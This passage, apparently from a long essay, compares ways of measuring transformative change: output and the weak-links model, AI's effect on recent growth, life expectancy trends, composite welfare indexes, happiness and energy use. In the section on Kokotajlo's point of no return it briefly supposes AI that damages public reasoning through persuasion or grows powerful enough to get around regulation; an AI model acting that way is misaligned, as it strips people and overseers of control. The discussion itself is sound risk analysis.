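Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this into a model of the US economy. Production in their model consists of many tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, which combine into total output Y:

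Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, so every task is essential. They call the scarce tasks weak links, because these tasks would limit output even with infinite amounts of everything else.

The formula becomes much simpler if σ is one half, a value chosen here only for the arithmetic. Then 1/Y is the sum of all the terms 1/Yᵢ, and each task's share of the economy is Y/Yᵢ. Take a sector that starts with 10% of the economy, and hold everything else fixed:

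| Sector's output | Total output | Sector's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 109.9 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 111.0 | 0.1% |
| Unlimited | 111.1 | Practically zero |

The first tenfold improvement raises total output by almost 10%. The second, an equally large technical achievement, adds only about 1%. Further progress in this sector cannot lift the total past 111.1, because the other 90% of the economy has not changed. By the same arithmetic, unlimited output from a sector the size of US software, about 2% of GDP, would raise the total by about 2%.

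Meanwhile, the slow sectors take up a growing share of spending and increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows. Economists call this the Baumol effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies it to research, where the tasks that AI cannot yet do come to dominate the effective cost and hold back overall progress.

Whether this is a flaw in output as a measure depends on what one wants to know. Total output values each good at the price of a little more of it. That is appropriate for judging how much the economy can produce, since a world with unlimited light but no better medicine or housing is not vastly more productive. It is less appropriate for judging how different life has become. A household pays little for light but would pay a great deal to avoid losing it, and total output excludes that difference. Ordinary working life can also change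 without much effect on total output. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* gives the example of computers replacing typists and raises the question of which statistic would have shown it.

### Decisive change before growth

Kokotajlo, who wrote his essay at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objects that even perfectly measured output might accelerate too late to be useful. His concern is what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He expects this to be an extended period rather than a single day, and he thinks there is a good chance it will come before world growth speeds up.

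He starts from the premise that faster growth and a point of no return would both result from advances in AI. Each would require certain capabilities and follow them after some delay. Because those capabilities and delays may differ, anyone who expects the two events to happen at the same time has to explain why.

He then describes several ways in which the point of no return could come first. A single system that advises a political faction might be worth running at a million dollars a day, whereas speeding up the world economy requires AI that is cheaper than people across many jobs. Economic change could also take longer, because new products need designing, testing and factories and have to compete with established firms, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. Rival governments might keep their best systems secret, so that nobody could use them commercially. Tools for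 persuasion might damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer deal with the risks. In an addition to the essay, he credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with suggesting that regulation could hold back AI's economic effects until a system became powerful enough to get around it.

Kokotajlo uses the European conquests as his historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thinks it was already fairly clear by then which cultures would dominate the world. Yet on the chart he uses, world output in 1700 still seems to be on the same trend as in antiquity. The usual starting date for the Industrial Revolution is 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Someone who waited for world output to accelerate would have noticed the change long after it was too late for most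 of the conquered peoples to do anything about it.

One reader of the essay disputed the dates. Population estimates suggest that growth was already unusual by 1700. The population of the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% from 1500 to 1700, and the world's growth rate doubled from 0.09% to 0.18%. Kokotajlo replied that the point of no return had passed before the faster growth became clear, and that an observer could have attributed it to recovery and noise. But he conceded that the case supported his argument less than he had thought. The figures for Spain support his argument better, since its population growth barely changed, from 0.11% to 0.13% a year, even though it had conquered much of the Americas by 1700.

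Kokotajlo also answers three general objections:

- Every measure is imperfect, and output is at least concrete. He replies that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one.
- Large commercial uses of AI should come before any point of no return, so their absence (he was writing in 2020) was evidence that it was not close. He agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better measure than world output.
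- There are more ways to be useful than to be dangerous, so some acceleration should come first. He replies that faster growth requires automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then at least one dangerous ability could well be among them.

One reader, Matthew Barnett, noted that major technologies have generally come well before the productivity growth they caused. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that the steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly restructuring, so such a technology may even lower output at first. Another reader, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (whose own test for the speed of AI progress uses doublings of world output), told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate first. He argued that product cycles should be much shorter for AI than for past technologies, so companies could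 deploy a system and speed up the economy before a substantially better one existed.

Kokotajlo's essay shows that the point of no return could come before or after faster growth in output, which is most of what he claims. It does less to show that the point of no return will probably come first, since he does not estimate how likely each scenario is. Jones gives him some support by arguing that weak links, which he thinks will slow the gains from AI, may also bring the dangers forward. Growth requires automating nearly every link in a chain, but someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system. If Jones is right, the same weak links that lead many economists to expect slow growth in output also make output a poor warning signal. Output may still be a good measure for someone who wants to know how much richer people will become.

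### Growth now and the economists' forecasts

World output shows no break from its past trend so far. It grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the IMF expects growth to slow to 3.1% in 2026 before recovering to 3.4% in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year but warns of risks* (2026). All three rates are below the average for 2000 to 2019. Population is growing by a little under 1% a year, so output per person is rising by just over 2%. War in the Middle East has raised energy prices, so the slowdown in 2026 does not show that AI has had no effect. Strong investment in AI is offsetting that shock and keeping world growth above 3%, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026).

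Data centre construction has raised US GDP by less than its scale would suggest. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of US GDP, or $840 billion a year. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare this with a scenario in which such spending stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending amounted to 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The gap is almost entirely due to imports, since US companies buy most of the equipment abroad. The gain rises to about 0.6% when the estimate includes the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend more.

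That 0.6% is the total increase in the level of GDP since mid-2024, so it added only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. It also comes from demand rather than from AI raising productivity. Furman leaves productivity gains out of the simulation and says the signs of them are "debatable and not large". He warns that the estimate comes from only one model. The choice between national and world output matters too, because the imported equipment counts in the output of the countries that make it, such as South Korea and Malaysia.

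Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appeared small, and that the recent improvement probably had causes older than generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Kokotajlo's preferred measure has moved much more. Furman calculates that seven companies tied to the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched in 2022. Their value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and Furman thinks the gains could disappear.

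Most estimates of AI's near-term effect on annual growth are a fraction of a percentage point. In the research that Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu's estimate is the lowest, at about 0.07 points a year of extra productivity growth, and Aghion and Simon Bunel's is 0.5 to 1.3 points. These figures are weak evidence about whether AI could ever raise growth tenfold, because Aghion and Bunel start from the tasks that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could help with, and Acemoglu considers what he regards as realistic adoption in the near term. Ordinary economic policy also changes growth by amounts on this scale. Wolfers, in *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?*, says economists would be thrilled if AI raised US growth from 2% to 3%.

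Jones and Tonetti look further ahead. In their main simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth speeds up for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In their extreme case, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and output becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy could do that, so the result is better read as the point where the model breaks down. Output explodes only when machines take over the last "weak links", the tasks that limit production. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. They estimated which tasks firms had automated in each period by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

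Nordhaus was also sceptical. He tested economic data for signs of an approaching acceleration and concluded that growth of 20% a year was at least a century away, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). But data from before a technology exists provide limited evidence of its effects, just as growth figures from 1700 would have given little indication that growth would later reach 3%.

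The case for explosive growth starts from the fact that firms today can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine tends to add less than the one before. If AI could do everything workers do, firms could invest their profits in more AI labour, which would produce more output to invest. Doubling both the machines and the AI workers would double output, and the ideas those workers came up with would raise it further. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as a return to increasing returns to scale, and something similar seems to have driven growth before industrialisation, when larger harvests fed more people and more people had more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, and conclude that none of them rules out a tenfold acceleration in growth, but that nobody should be confident it will happen. They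 estimate that if AI can broadly replace human labour, the odds of such an acceleration by 2100 are roughly even.

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that much of the disagreement is about how tightly weak links constrain growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects mainly to Jones and Tonetti's timing. Their fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation to bring growth of at least 30% by then.

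Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked directly for forecasts. Their respondents included 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy and 38 superforecasters, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of about 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of around 2%. The survey also asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Even in that scenario, the economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year up to 2050, a rate the US economy has reached before.

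AI like that would probably meet Karnofsky's longer definition of transformative, because it could do most of the jobs of 2016. Yet the economists forecast that US growth would still be far below ten times its usual 2%. That seems low, given that the scenario's robots can work in any home or factory and its automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. The remaining obstacles would have to be mostly regulation, slow adoption, energy and the time it takes to build things. Those obstacles are real, and the economists cited several of them.

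One superforecaster in the survey, who writes Bayesian Investor, forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. At that rate, the US economy would grow to about 260 times its size over the period, whereas at 3.5% a year it would only double. Faster progress in AI might not bring experts' forecasts closer together, because Karger and colleagues found that their long-run disagreement was mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

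## Using length and quality of life as the measure

People want wealth mostly for what it does for their lives. Suppose an economy grew thirtyfold by building machines that built more machines, while people ate, aged and died as before. Someone who judges change by how long and how well people live would not call that transformative, but might call a future transformative if hardly anyone died before 100, even if output stagnated. This measure also avoids some of the problems with price indexes, because researchers can use death records to count how many more children survive without pricing the medicine that saved them.

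The drawback of this measure is that it makes the meaning of "transformative" depend on a view of what matters, so two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether lives have changed. The measure also leaves out shifts in who holds power, which Dafoe's definition includes.

### How life expectancy works

Length of life has the best records. To calculate life expectancy at birth, a statistician applies one year's death rates, age by age, to an imaginary group of newborns, then divides the total years they live by their original number. If S(x) is the share still alive at age x, then life expectancy is approximately

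e = ½ + S(1) + S(2) + S(3) + …

Child deaths strongly affect life expectancy. Suppose 40 of every 100 newborns die at age 2 and the other 60 die at age 60. Life expectancy is then 36.8 years. If child deaths fall to 5 in 100, it rises to 57.1, even though adults live no longer than before. Reducing child deaths cannot produce a gain that large again, because eliminating the rest would raise life expectancy only to 60. Any further rise would have to come from adults living longer.

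In Switzerland, about half the rise in life expectancy since the 1870s came from longer lives and half from deaths bunching into a narrower range of ages, according to *A set of indicators for decomposing the secular increase of life expectancy*. Gains have since come increasingly from old age. *A Bayesian Model of Later Life Mortality Trends and Implications for Longevity* (Ashwin and Scott, 2025) attributes over 80% of the gains in 18 rich countries since 1968 to lower death rates in later life.

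Life expectancy is calculated from a single year's death rates, so it can also show abrupt changes that hardly anyone's lifespan will reflect. *Indirect effects of the COVID-19 pandemic* puts the life expectancy of Bulgarian women at 78.6 years in 2019 and 75.0 in 2021. Girls born in 2021 will die 3.6 years earlier on average only if pandemic death rates last all their lives.

Maximum lifespan is the greatest age anyone has reached. Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997 aged 122, holds the verified record, according to ZME Science. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) notes that average life expectancy in the longest-lived countries rose between 1990 and 2019, but maximum lifespan did not. The record is a noisy statistic because it depends on luck and on how many people reach 110. Ashwin and Scott use a steadier measure,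 an age that almost nobody outlives, and project that it will rise.

Maximum lifespan matters here because the average can never exceed it. Life expectancy could rise from 85 to 100 without anyone breaking Calment's record, but it can't reach Bostrom's posthuman threshold of 500 years unless people age differently. Anyone who draws a straight line from today's averages to 500 is assuming that aging will change.

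### The record trend and the slowdown

*Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) describes the best-known trend in this field, the rise in the highest female life expectancy of any country in each year. This record rose from a little over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan by about 2000. It increased by 0.243 years per year, and a straight line fits the points almost perfectly (r² = 0.992). The men's record rose by 0.222 years per year.

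Oeppen and Vaupel compared this line with a long series of failed predictions. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could never pass 64.75 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already passed it. Later experts proposed higher limits, which were exceeded on average five years after publication. Oeppen and Vaupel concluded that the central forecast should extend the line, which would take record life expectancy to 100 in about six decades.

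*Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* challenges the trend line, reporting that progress was slower in the recent phase, when most gains came from treating heart disease, than during the earlier fight against infections. The country with the highest life expectancy has also changed over time, so no single population has followed the whole trend.

Oeppen and Vaupel's list of broken ceilings includes one from S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher who argued in 1990 that life expectancy was unlikely to exceed about 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues revisited the question using data from 1990 to 2019 for Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Hong Kong and the United States. Gains in life expectancy had slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May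 Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Even in Hong Kong, they expected only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

Olshansky's team found it implausible that this century will bring "radical life extension", which they defined as a gain in life expectancy of at least 0.3 years per year. That finding does not refute the earlier trend, because record female life expectancy never rose by an average of 0.3 years per year over the 160 years that Oeppen and Vaupel studied. University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* gives the average gain in the longest-lived populations since 1990 as six and a half years. Over 29 years, that is 0.22 years per year, only slightly below the earlier trend. Better evidence for a slowdown is that gains shrank within the period, and that Japanese women's life expectancy rose only from almost 85 around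 2000 to 87.6 in 2019, or roughly 0.15 years per year.

The team also calculated how long Japanese women would live if radical life extension had continued. About one in five would live past 120, and 6% would reach 150. Olshansky hoped readers would find this ridiculous. The figures look absurd beside the record lifespan of 122, but that comparison uses a level baseline and doesn't show when the trend must end.

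Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, avoided the snapshot problem by following people born in the same year through their lives. Since most people born after 1938 are still alive, the researchers used six methods to forecast the remaining deaths in 23 rich countries. In the leading country, people born in each year from 1900 to 1938 lived 0.46 years longer on average than those born the year before. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecasts put that gain at 0.22 to 0.29 years. At the old pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but in the forecasts no group born by 2000 reaches that average.

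Forecasting methods have underestimated lifespans before, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the six on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they could already observe. Past errors equaled 13% to 79% of the shortfall now forecast, depending on the method. An error at the upper end would leave only a modest slowdown. The evidence from children is firmer because their deaths are already on record. In Switzerland, ages under 20 account for 70% of the slowdown. Even if death rates from now on fell twice as fast as forecast, the Swiss gain would be 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 for the earlier generations.

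(The new cohort pace of 0.22 to 0.29 happens to resemble the old record trend of 0.243. They measure different things, and anyone who compared them directly would conclude that nothing had changed.)

A slowdown in life expectancy gains need not mean that a biological limit is near. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, divided 13 Western European countries into 450 regions. In the tenth of regions with the lowest male life expectancy, the annual gain for men fell from 129 days in the 1990s to 59 in the 2010s. In the tenth with the highest, it fell only from 90 days to 77. The regions furthest from any limit therefore slowed the most. Bonnet and colleagues link the slowdown to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, particularly in Germany and France.

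They describe gains in the leading regions as stable, which fits men better than women. The old record trend was 81 days a year for men and 89 for women. Men in the leading regions are still gaining at close to that rate, but women there gained 60 days a year in the 1990s and 44 in the 2010s, about half the old pace. Ashwin and Scott also find no sign of an approaching limit, though they too project slower gains.

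Suppose life expectancy for Japanese women rises from 87.6 in 2019 to 100 in 2070. That is a gain of 0.243 years per year, the same pace at which record life expectancy rose from 1840 to 2000, so this future is ordinary by that baseline. But it is about 60% faster than the pace of the past two decades, at which life expectancy would not reach 100 until about 2100. It is not radical life extension by Olshansky's definition, although no nation has ever had a life expectancy near 100. The recent pace seems the better guide to what will happen without new kinds of medicine, because much of the long trend came from reducing child deaths, which are now nearly gone. The long trend is better for judging how unusual such a gain would be in modern history.

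Added years may also be spent in poor health. Between 1990 and 2016, life expectancy in the United States rose by 4.5 years for men and 2.4 for women, but men spent about a quarter of the extra time in poor health and women a third, according to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*. Healthy life expectancy excludes those years, so it would show a smaller gain. But it depends on surveys and on judgments about what counts as disability, so it has no long historical record.

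### When wealth and health move apart

The adoption of farming is the largest known case in which different measures of change point in opposite directions. Karnofsky, in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, uses estimates that the world's population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 10 million by 7,000 BCE. Total output must have risen, since more people needed food. Yet he guesses that life became noticeably worse for the average person. Settled societies had more formal hierarchy than nomadic bands and often kept slaves, and the evidence he found suggests that their rate of violent death was about twice as high.

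Farming can support more people even as their lives get worse. It gets far more food from each square kilometre, and women who stay in one place can have children closer together. The extra food therefore went mostly to feeding more people, while crowding and livestock spread disease.

The physical evidence on whether farming worsened health is mixed. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) found that early European farmers were nearly four centimetres shorter than their DNA predicted. Many earlier studies of bones found more signs of disease and poor nutrition after farming began. But Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that a bone only shows damage if its owner survived long enough for the damage to form, so damaged skeletons can come from a healthier population than undamaged ones. Karnofsky's height figures show little change, with averages of 1.60 to 1.68 metres for men before farming and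 1.64 to 1.69 for later Europeans.

The effect of farming on lifespan depends on how long foragers lived. Modern hunter-gatherers have a life expectancy of around 35, about the same as Sweden in the eighteenth century, whereas some archaeological estimates for prehistoric people are close to 20. If 35 is right, thousands of years of farming did not lengthen life and perhaps shortened it. If 20 is right, health may have been improving slowly all along, and Karnofsky says this could change his mind. Farming probably damaged health in many early communities, but this is much less certain than the claim that it multiplied the population.

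Early industrial Britain has far better records, but historians still disagree about how much workers' living standards improved. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Charles Feinstein similarly found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had earlier estimated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. The dispute is largely about prices, because real wages depend on what workers paid for bread, clothing and rent.

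Heights suggest a decline for part of the period. Roderick Floud and colleagues used military records to show that men born around 1850 were shorter than men born in the 1820s. Howard Bodenhorn and colleagues objected that Britain's army relied on volunteers. If civilian wages rose, taller and healthier men had better options than enlisting, so recruits could have become shorter while the population did not.

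People died much younger in the cities. Around 1841, the statistician William Farr put life expectancy at 45 in rural Surrey and 26 in Liverpool. The national figure stayed near 40 from the 1820s to the 1860s, partly because so many people were moving to the least healthy places. Suppose people live 45 years on average in the countryside and 30 in cities. If the urban share of the population rises from 20% to 50%, the national average falls from 42 to 37.5, even though neither place has become less healthy.

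In 1840, an observer tracking output would have seen an upward break in the trend, one tracking wages might have seen very little change, and one tracking deaths in Liverpool would have seen a disaster. By 1900 the measures mostly agreed, so the conflict isn't visible on charts that cover thousands of years, such as Muehlhauser's.

### Combining income and health

When measures disagree, one response is to combine them. Rijpma's *A composite view on inequality and well-being*, part of the OECD's *How Was Life?* project, merges ten measures using country data going back to 1820, including output per person, real wages, height, life expectancy, education, democracy and working hours. Its statistical model estimates what the measures have in common and gives the most weight to those that move with the others. Life expectancy and years of education get the highest weights.

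| Country | 1820 | 1870 | 1910 | 1950 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.31 | 0.65 | 1.09 | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| United Kingdom | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 1.47 | 2.87 |
| China | −0.45 | −0.54 | −0.52 | −0.27 | 1.21 |
| India | −0.59 | −0.78 | −0.84 | −0.29 | 0.77 |

By this measure, Britain improved about four times as fast after 1950 as it did between 1820 and 1870. India got worse for most of a century, and nearly all of China's gain came after 1950. The nineteenth-century scores are uncertain, since some of the underlying figures are what Rijpma calls guesstimates.

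The scores have no natural zero, so growth rates and doubling times do not apply to them. The weights also reflect correlation rather than importance. Biodiversity has a negative weight, so a country with less of it scores higher, other things equal. Homicide has very little weight. Rijpma acknowledges that the method does not guarantee satisfactory trade-offs, but defends it as more disciplined than leaving readers to summarize the data themselves.

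Charles Jones and Peter Klenow took a different route in *Beyond GDP?* (2016). They asked what fraction of American consumption would leave someone indifferent between a life in the United States and a life in another country. A simplified version of their formula, with only consumption and length of life, is

ln λ = ((e₁ − e₀) / e₀) × (u + ln c₁) + ln (c₁ / c₀)

Here λ is the fraction Jones and Klenow are looking for, e is life expectancy and c is consumption per person. The subscript 0 marks the United States and 1 marks the other country. Consumption is scaled so that c₀ = 1. The constant u sets how much a year of life is worth compared with consumption. Jones and Klenow put it at about 5, based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death.

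France is their best-known example. In the mid-2000s, its consumption per person was about 60% of the American level, but its life expectancy was about 80 years, compared with 77 in the United States. The first term is (3/77) × (5 + ln 0.6), or 0.17, and the second is ln 0.6, or −0.51. Their sum is about −0.34, so λ is 71%. Longer life alone therefore raises French welfare from 60% to 71% of the American level. The full formula also counts leisure and equality, where France does better too, and gives about 92%, compared with 67% for output per person.

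This measure allows comparisons between different kinds of future. At American levels of consumption, raising life expectancy from 80 to 117 is worth as much as a tenfold rise in consumption. Doubling it to 160 is worth a 148-fold rise, which would take about 170 years at 3% growth. But that last multiple depends heavily on u, and falls to 55 if u is 4. Jones and Klenow designed the formula for differences between existing countries, and what people will pay for a slightly safer job is weak evidence of what they would pay for eighty more years of life.

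The formula also fails for the distant past. When consumption falls below about 0.7% of the modern American level, u + ln c becomes negative and the formula counts a longer life as a loss. Pre-industrial output per person was roughly at that level, according to the DeLong estimates that Muehlhauser used. Hardly anyone would accept that medieval peasants were better off dying sooner, so the formula needs a different u, or a different form, before it can serve as a baseline for that period.

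### Happiness as a baseline

Muehlhauser left happiness out for lack of long-run data, though asking people about their lives seems natural if what matters is how they experience them. The gap is permanent, because nobody can recover people's answers from bones or tax records. Researchers have surveyed happiness systematically only since the mid-twentieth century, and in much of the world only since the 2000s. A baseline for happiness therefore covers a few decades in which the countries with the best data were already industrial, and includes neither of the usual reference events.

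The survey scale also has a maximum. A common question asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. A country that averages 7 can rise by only 3 points, or 43%, however good life becomes. A score with a maximum can't keep growing by a fixed percentage, so a tenfold acceleration could last only briefly. The average would take 150 years to go from 7 to 10 at 0.02 points a year, and 15 years at ten times that pace.

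People may also change what they imagine at the top of the ladder. Someone who hears of treatments that keep 90-year-olds fit may picture a better "best possible life" and still answer 7, even if their own life has improved. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that Americans had become richer since the 1940s without becoming clearly happier. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that happiness does generally rise with income, both between countries and over time, although they agreed that the United States was an exception. If average scores stay flat, growth could be doing little for people, or people could have raised their standards, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

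On such a scale, a country that averages 7 has more room to fall than to rise, so a catastrophe would show up more clearly than an equally large improvement. Counting the people near the bottom partly avoids this problem. If the share who rate their lives at 3 or below fell from one in ten to one in a thousand, the average might rise by less than half a point, but severe dissatisfaction would have become a hundred times rarer.

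## Using energy use or computation as the measure

Energy use and computation can be measured in units that stay constant over time, without relying on prices, as measures of wealth do, or on what people say about their lives, as measures of happiness do. A kilocalorie heats the same amount of water in any century, and a multiplication has the same answer whether a clerk or a chip does it. Both quantities describe what a civilization can do. Most of the problems with using them as baselines arise because they don't measure how people benefited from the energy or the calculations.

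### Energy capture from foragers to today

Energy capture is all the energy a society takes from its surroundings, per person. As Muehlhauser explains, it includes food for people and their animals, fuel of every kind from firewood to nuclear power, and raw materials for clothing, building, pottery and metalwork. Muehlhauser used figures from Ian Morris, who estimated energy capture in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013) as one part of an index of social development. Morris started from modern statistics and Earl Cook's 1971 benchmark figures for societies at different stages. For periods without statistics, he relied on indirect evidence such as house sizes, animal bones and pollution from ancient smelting.

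His main figures for the leading region of the West are:

| Date | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 5,000 |
| 1 CE | 31,000 |
| 1700 | 32,000 |
| 1800 | 38,000 |
| 1900 | 92,000 |
| 2000 | 230,000 |

A person eats only 2,000 to 3,000 kilocalories a day, so nearly all the growth came from fuel, animal feed and materials. Energy capture rose about sixfold in the ten thousand years up to the Roman Empire and about sixfold again between 1800 and 2000, so the doubling time fell from roughly 3,800 years to 77. Farming therefore shows up clearly in this series, unlike in life expectancy, but the earlier rise was too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

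The early figures are uncertain. Some other estimates for the Roman Empire are less than half of Morris's. If these lower estimates are right, the seventeen centuries after Rome were a period of slow growth rather than none. The rise since 1800 would still be by far the fastest in the series.

Vaclav Smil, a historian of technology whom Bostrom cites, argues for measuring civilizations by their energy use. In *Energy and Civilization* (2017), he calls energy "the only universal currency" because getting anything done requires converting energy from one form to another. Morris adds that societies, like bodies, break down without energy.

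One weakness of the currency comparison is that people want heat, light and motion, and the amount they get from a unit of energy has risen enormously. The first steam engines turned less than 1% of the energy in their coal into useful work, while the best gas-fired power stations now turn about 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity. A 9-watt LED lamp gives about as much light as an old 60-watt bulb, so someone who replaces every bulb in a house with LEDs has the same light as before but a lower energy capture. Energy statistics therefore count some of the improvement in lighting as a decline. Price indexes also missed most of that improvement.

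### Why energy use went flat

This weakness has mattered most since the 1970s. According to the US Energy Information Administration, Americans used about 245,000 kilocalories of fuel and electricity per person per day in 1973 and a little over 190,000 in 2023. Over the same period, output per person grew about 2.3-fold after inflation. Britain and Germany also use less energy per person than in 1973. Worldwide, energy use per person has risen by about a quarter, much of it because China industrialized.

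Morris's sources already showed the flattening. His figure for the West in 2000, 230,000 kilocalories, is the same as the one Cook gave for the United States in 1970. On a chart covering twelve thousand years, the line still seems to rise steeply at the end because a thirty-year plateau takes up almost no width.

Energy use in the rich countries stopped growing around 1973 after two centuries of growth, which counts as a break under a trend baseline. Output kept growing, but more slowly. US output per person grew by about 2.5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and by about 1.7% a year afterwards.

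One reading is that rich countries learned to use less energy for each unit of output, which economists call decoupling. The United States now uses about a third as much energy per dollar of output as it did in 1973. Much of the saving is visible in ordinary equipment. A new American refrigerator is larger than a typical one from the mid-1970s but uses roughly a quarter of the electricity. The economy also shifted from heavy industry towards services. Some of the apparent saving comes from trade, since the energy used to make steel in China for an American buyer counts as Chinese energy use.

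J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and writer on nanotechnology, sees stagnation in the same curve. In *Where Is My Flying Car?* he describes a long trend of about 7% annual growth in the energy available to people, which he names after the historian Henry Adams. By his account, about 3 points came from population, 2 from better efficiency and 2 from higher use per person. Growth in use per person stopped in the 1970s. Had it continued, Americans would now each use about 660,000 kilocalories a day, more than three times the actual figure. Hall blames regulation, especially of nuclear power, and a culture that came to regard energy use as a vice. He also found that, of the technologies science fiction writers had predicted, those needing little energy, such as pocket communicators, mostly arrived, while those needing a lot, such as flying cars, mostly didn't.

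Hall's pattern is suggestive, but technologies that use a great deal of energy also tend to be loud, dangerous and expensive to build, so cheap power might not have been enough. Iceland offers a rough test. It has abundant hydroelectric and geothermal power and uses about twice as much energy per person as the United States. Most of its electricity goes to aluminium smelters, and daily life there isn't noticeably further along than in Denmark. (A small country could hardly have invented the missing technologies alone, so this counts against Hall only a little.)

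The two readings also conflict less than they seem to. Efficiency gains explain how output kept rising while energy use stayed flat, but they don't rule out that output would have risen faster with more energy. US growth slowed at about the same time, which fits Hall's view, though the oil shocks of the 1970s could explain both the slowdown and the flat energy use. Flat energy use probably stopped being a sign of a static society once efficiency was improving quickly. Energy capture is a much better guide for the period before 1800, when efficiency changed slowly.

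### The Kardashev scale and the heat limit

People who think about the very long term often use total energy rather than energy per person. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed sorting possible civilizations by the power they command, with types for the energy of a planet, a star and a galaxy. Carl Sagan, the American astronomer, later turned the types into a continuous scale:

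K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts, and each tenfold increase in P adds 0.1 to K. The world now uses about 19 terawatts, or 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The base-10 logarithm of that is 13.28, which gives K = 0.73.

| | Power | K |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million foragers at 5,000 kilocalories a day | 1.2 gigawatts | 0.31 |
| The world in 1800 | 0.65 terawatts | 0.58 |
| The world in 1973 | 7.7 terawatts | 0.69 |
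| The world now | 19 terawatts | 0.73 |
| Type I | 10,000 terawatts | 1 |
| Type II, roughly the output of a star | 10²⁶ watts | 2 |

On this scale, the period from foraging to 1800 was a bigger change than everything since, because power use grew more than 500-fold in that period and about 30-fold in the last two centuries. K measures only how much power a civilization uses, so it leaves out the speed of change, which some people may think is what made industrialization remarkable.

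Type I on the Kardashev scale corresponds roughly to Bostrom's threshold of a trillion people for a posthuman condition. A trillion people who each used as much energy as an American does today would use about 9,200 terawatts, which is very close to Type I. Ordinary growth in population and energy use would eventually reach that level. World energy use has grown by a little under 2% a year since 1973, and at 2% it would reach Type I in about 320 years.

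The physicist Tom Murphy has argued that on Earth such growth can't go on much longer than that. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so as a first approximation

T = 288 × (1 + P / S)^¼

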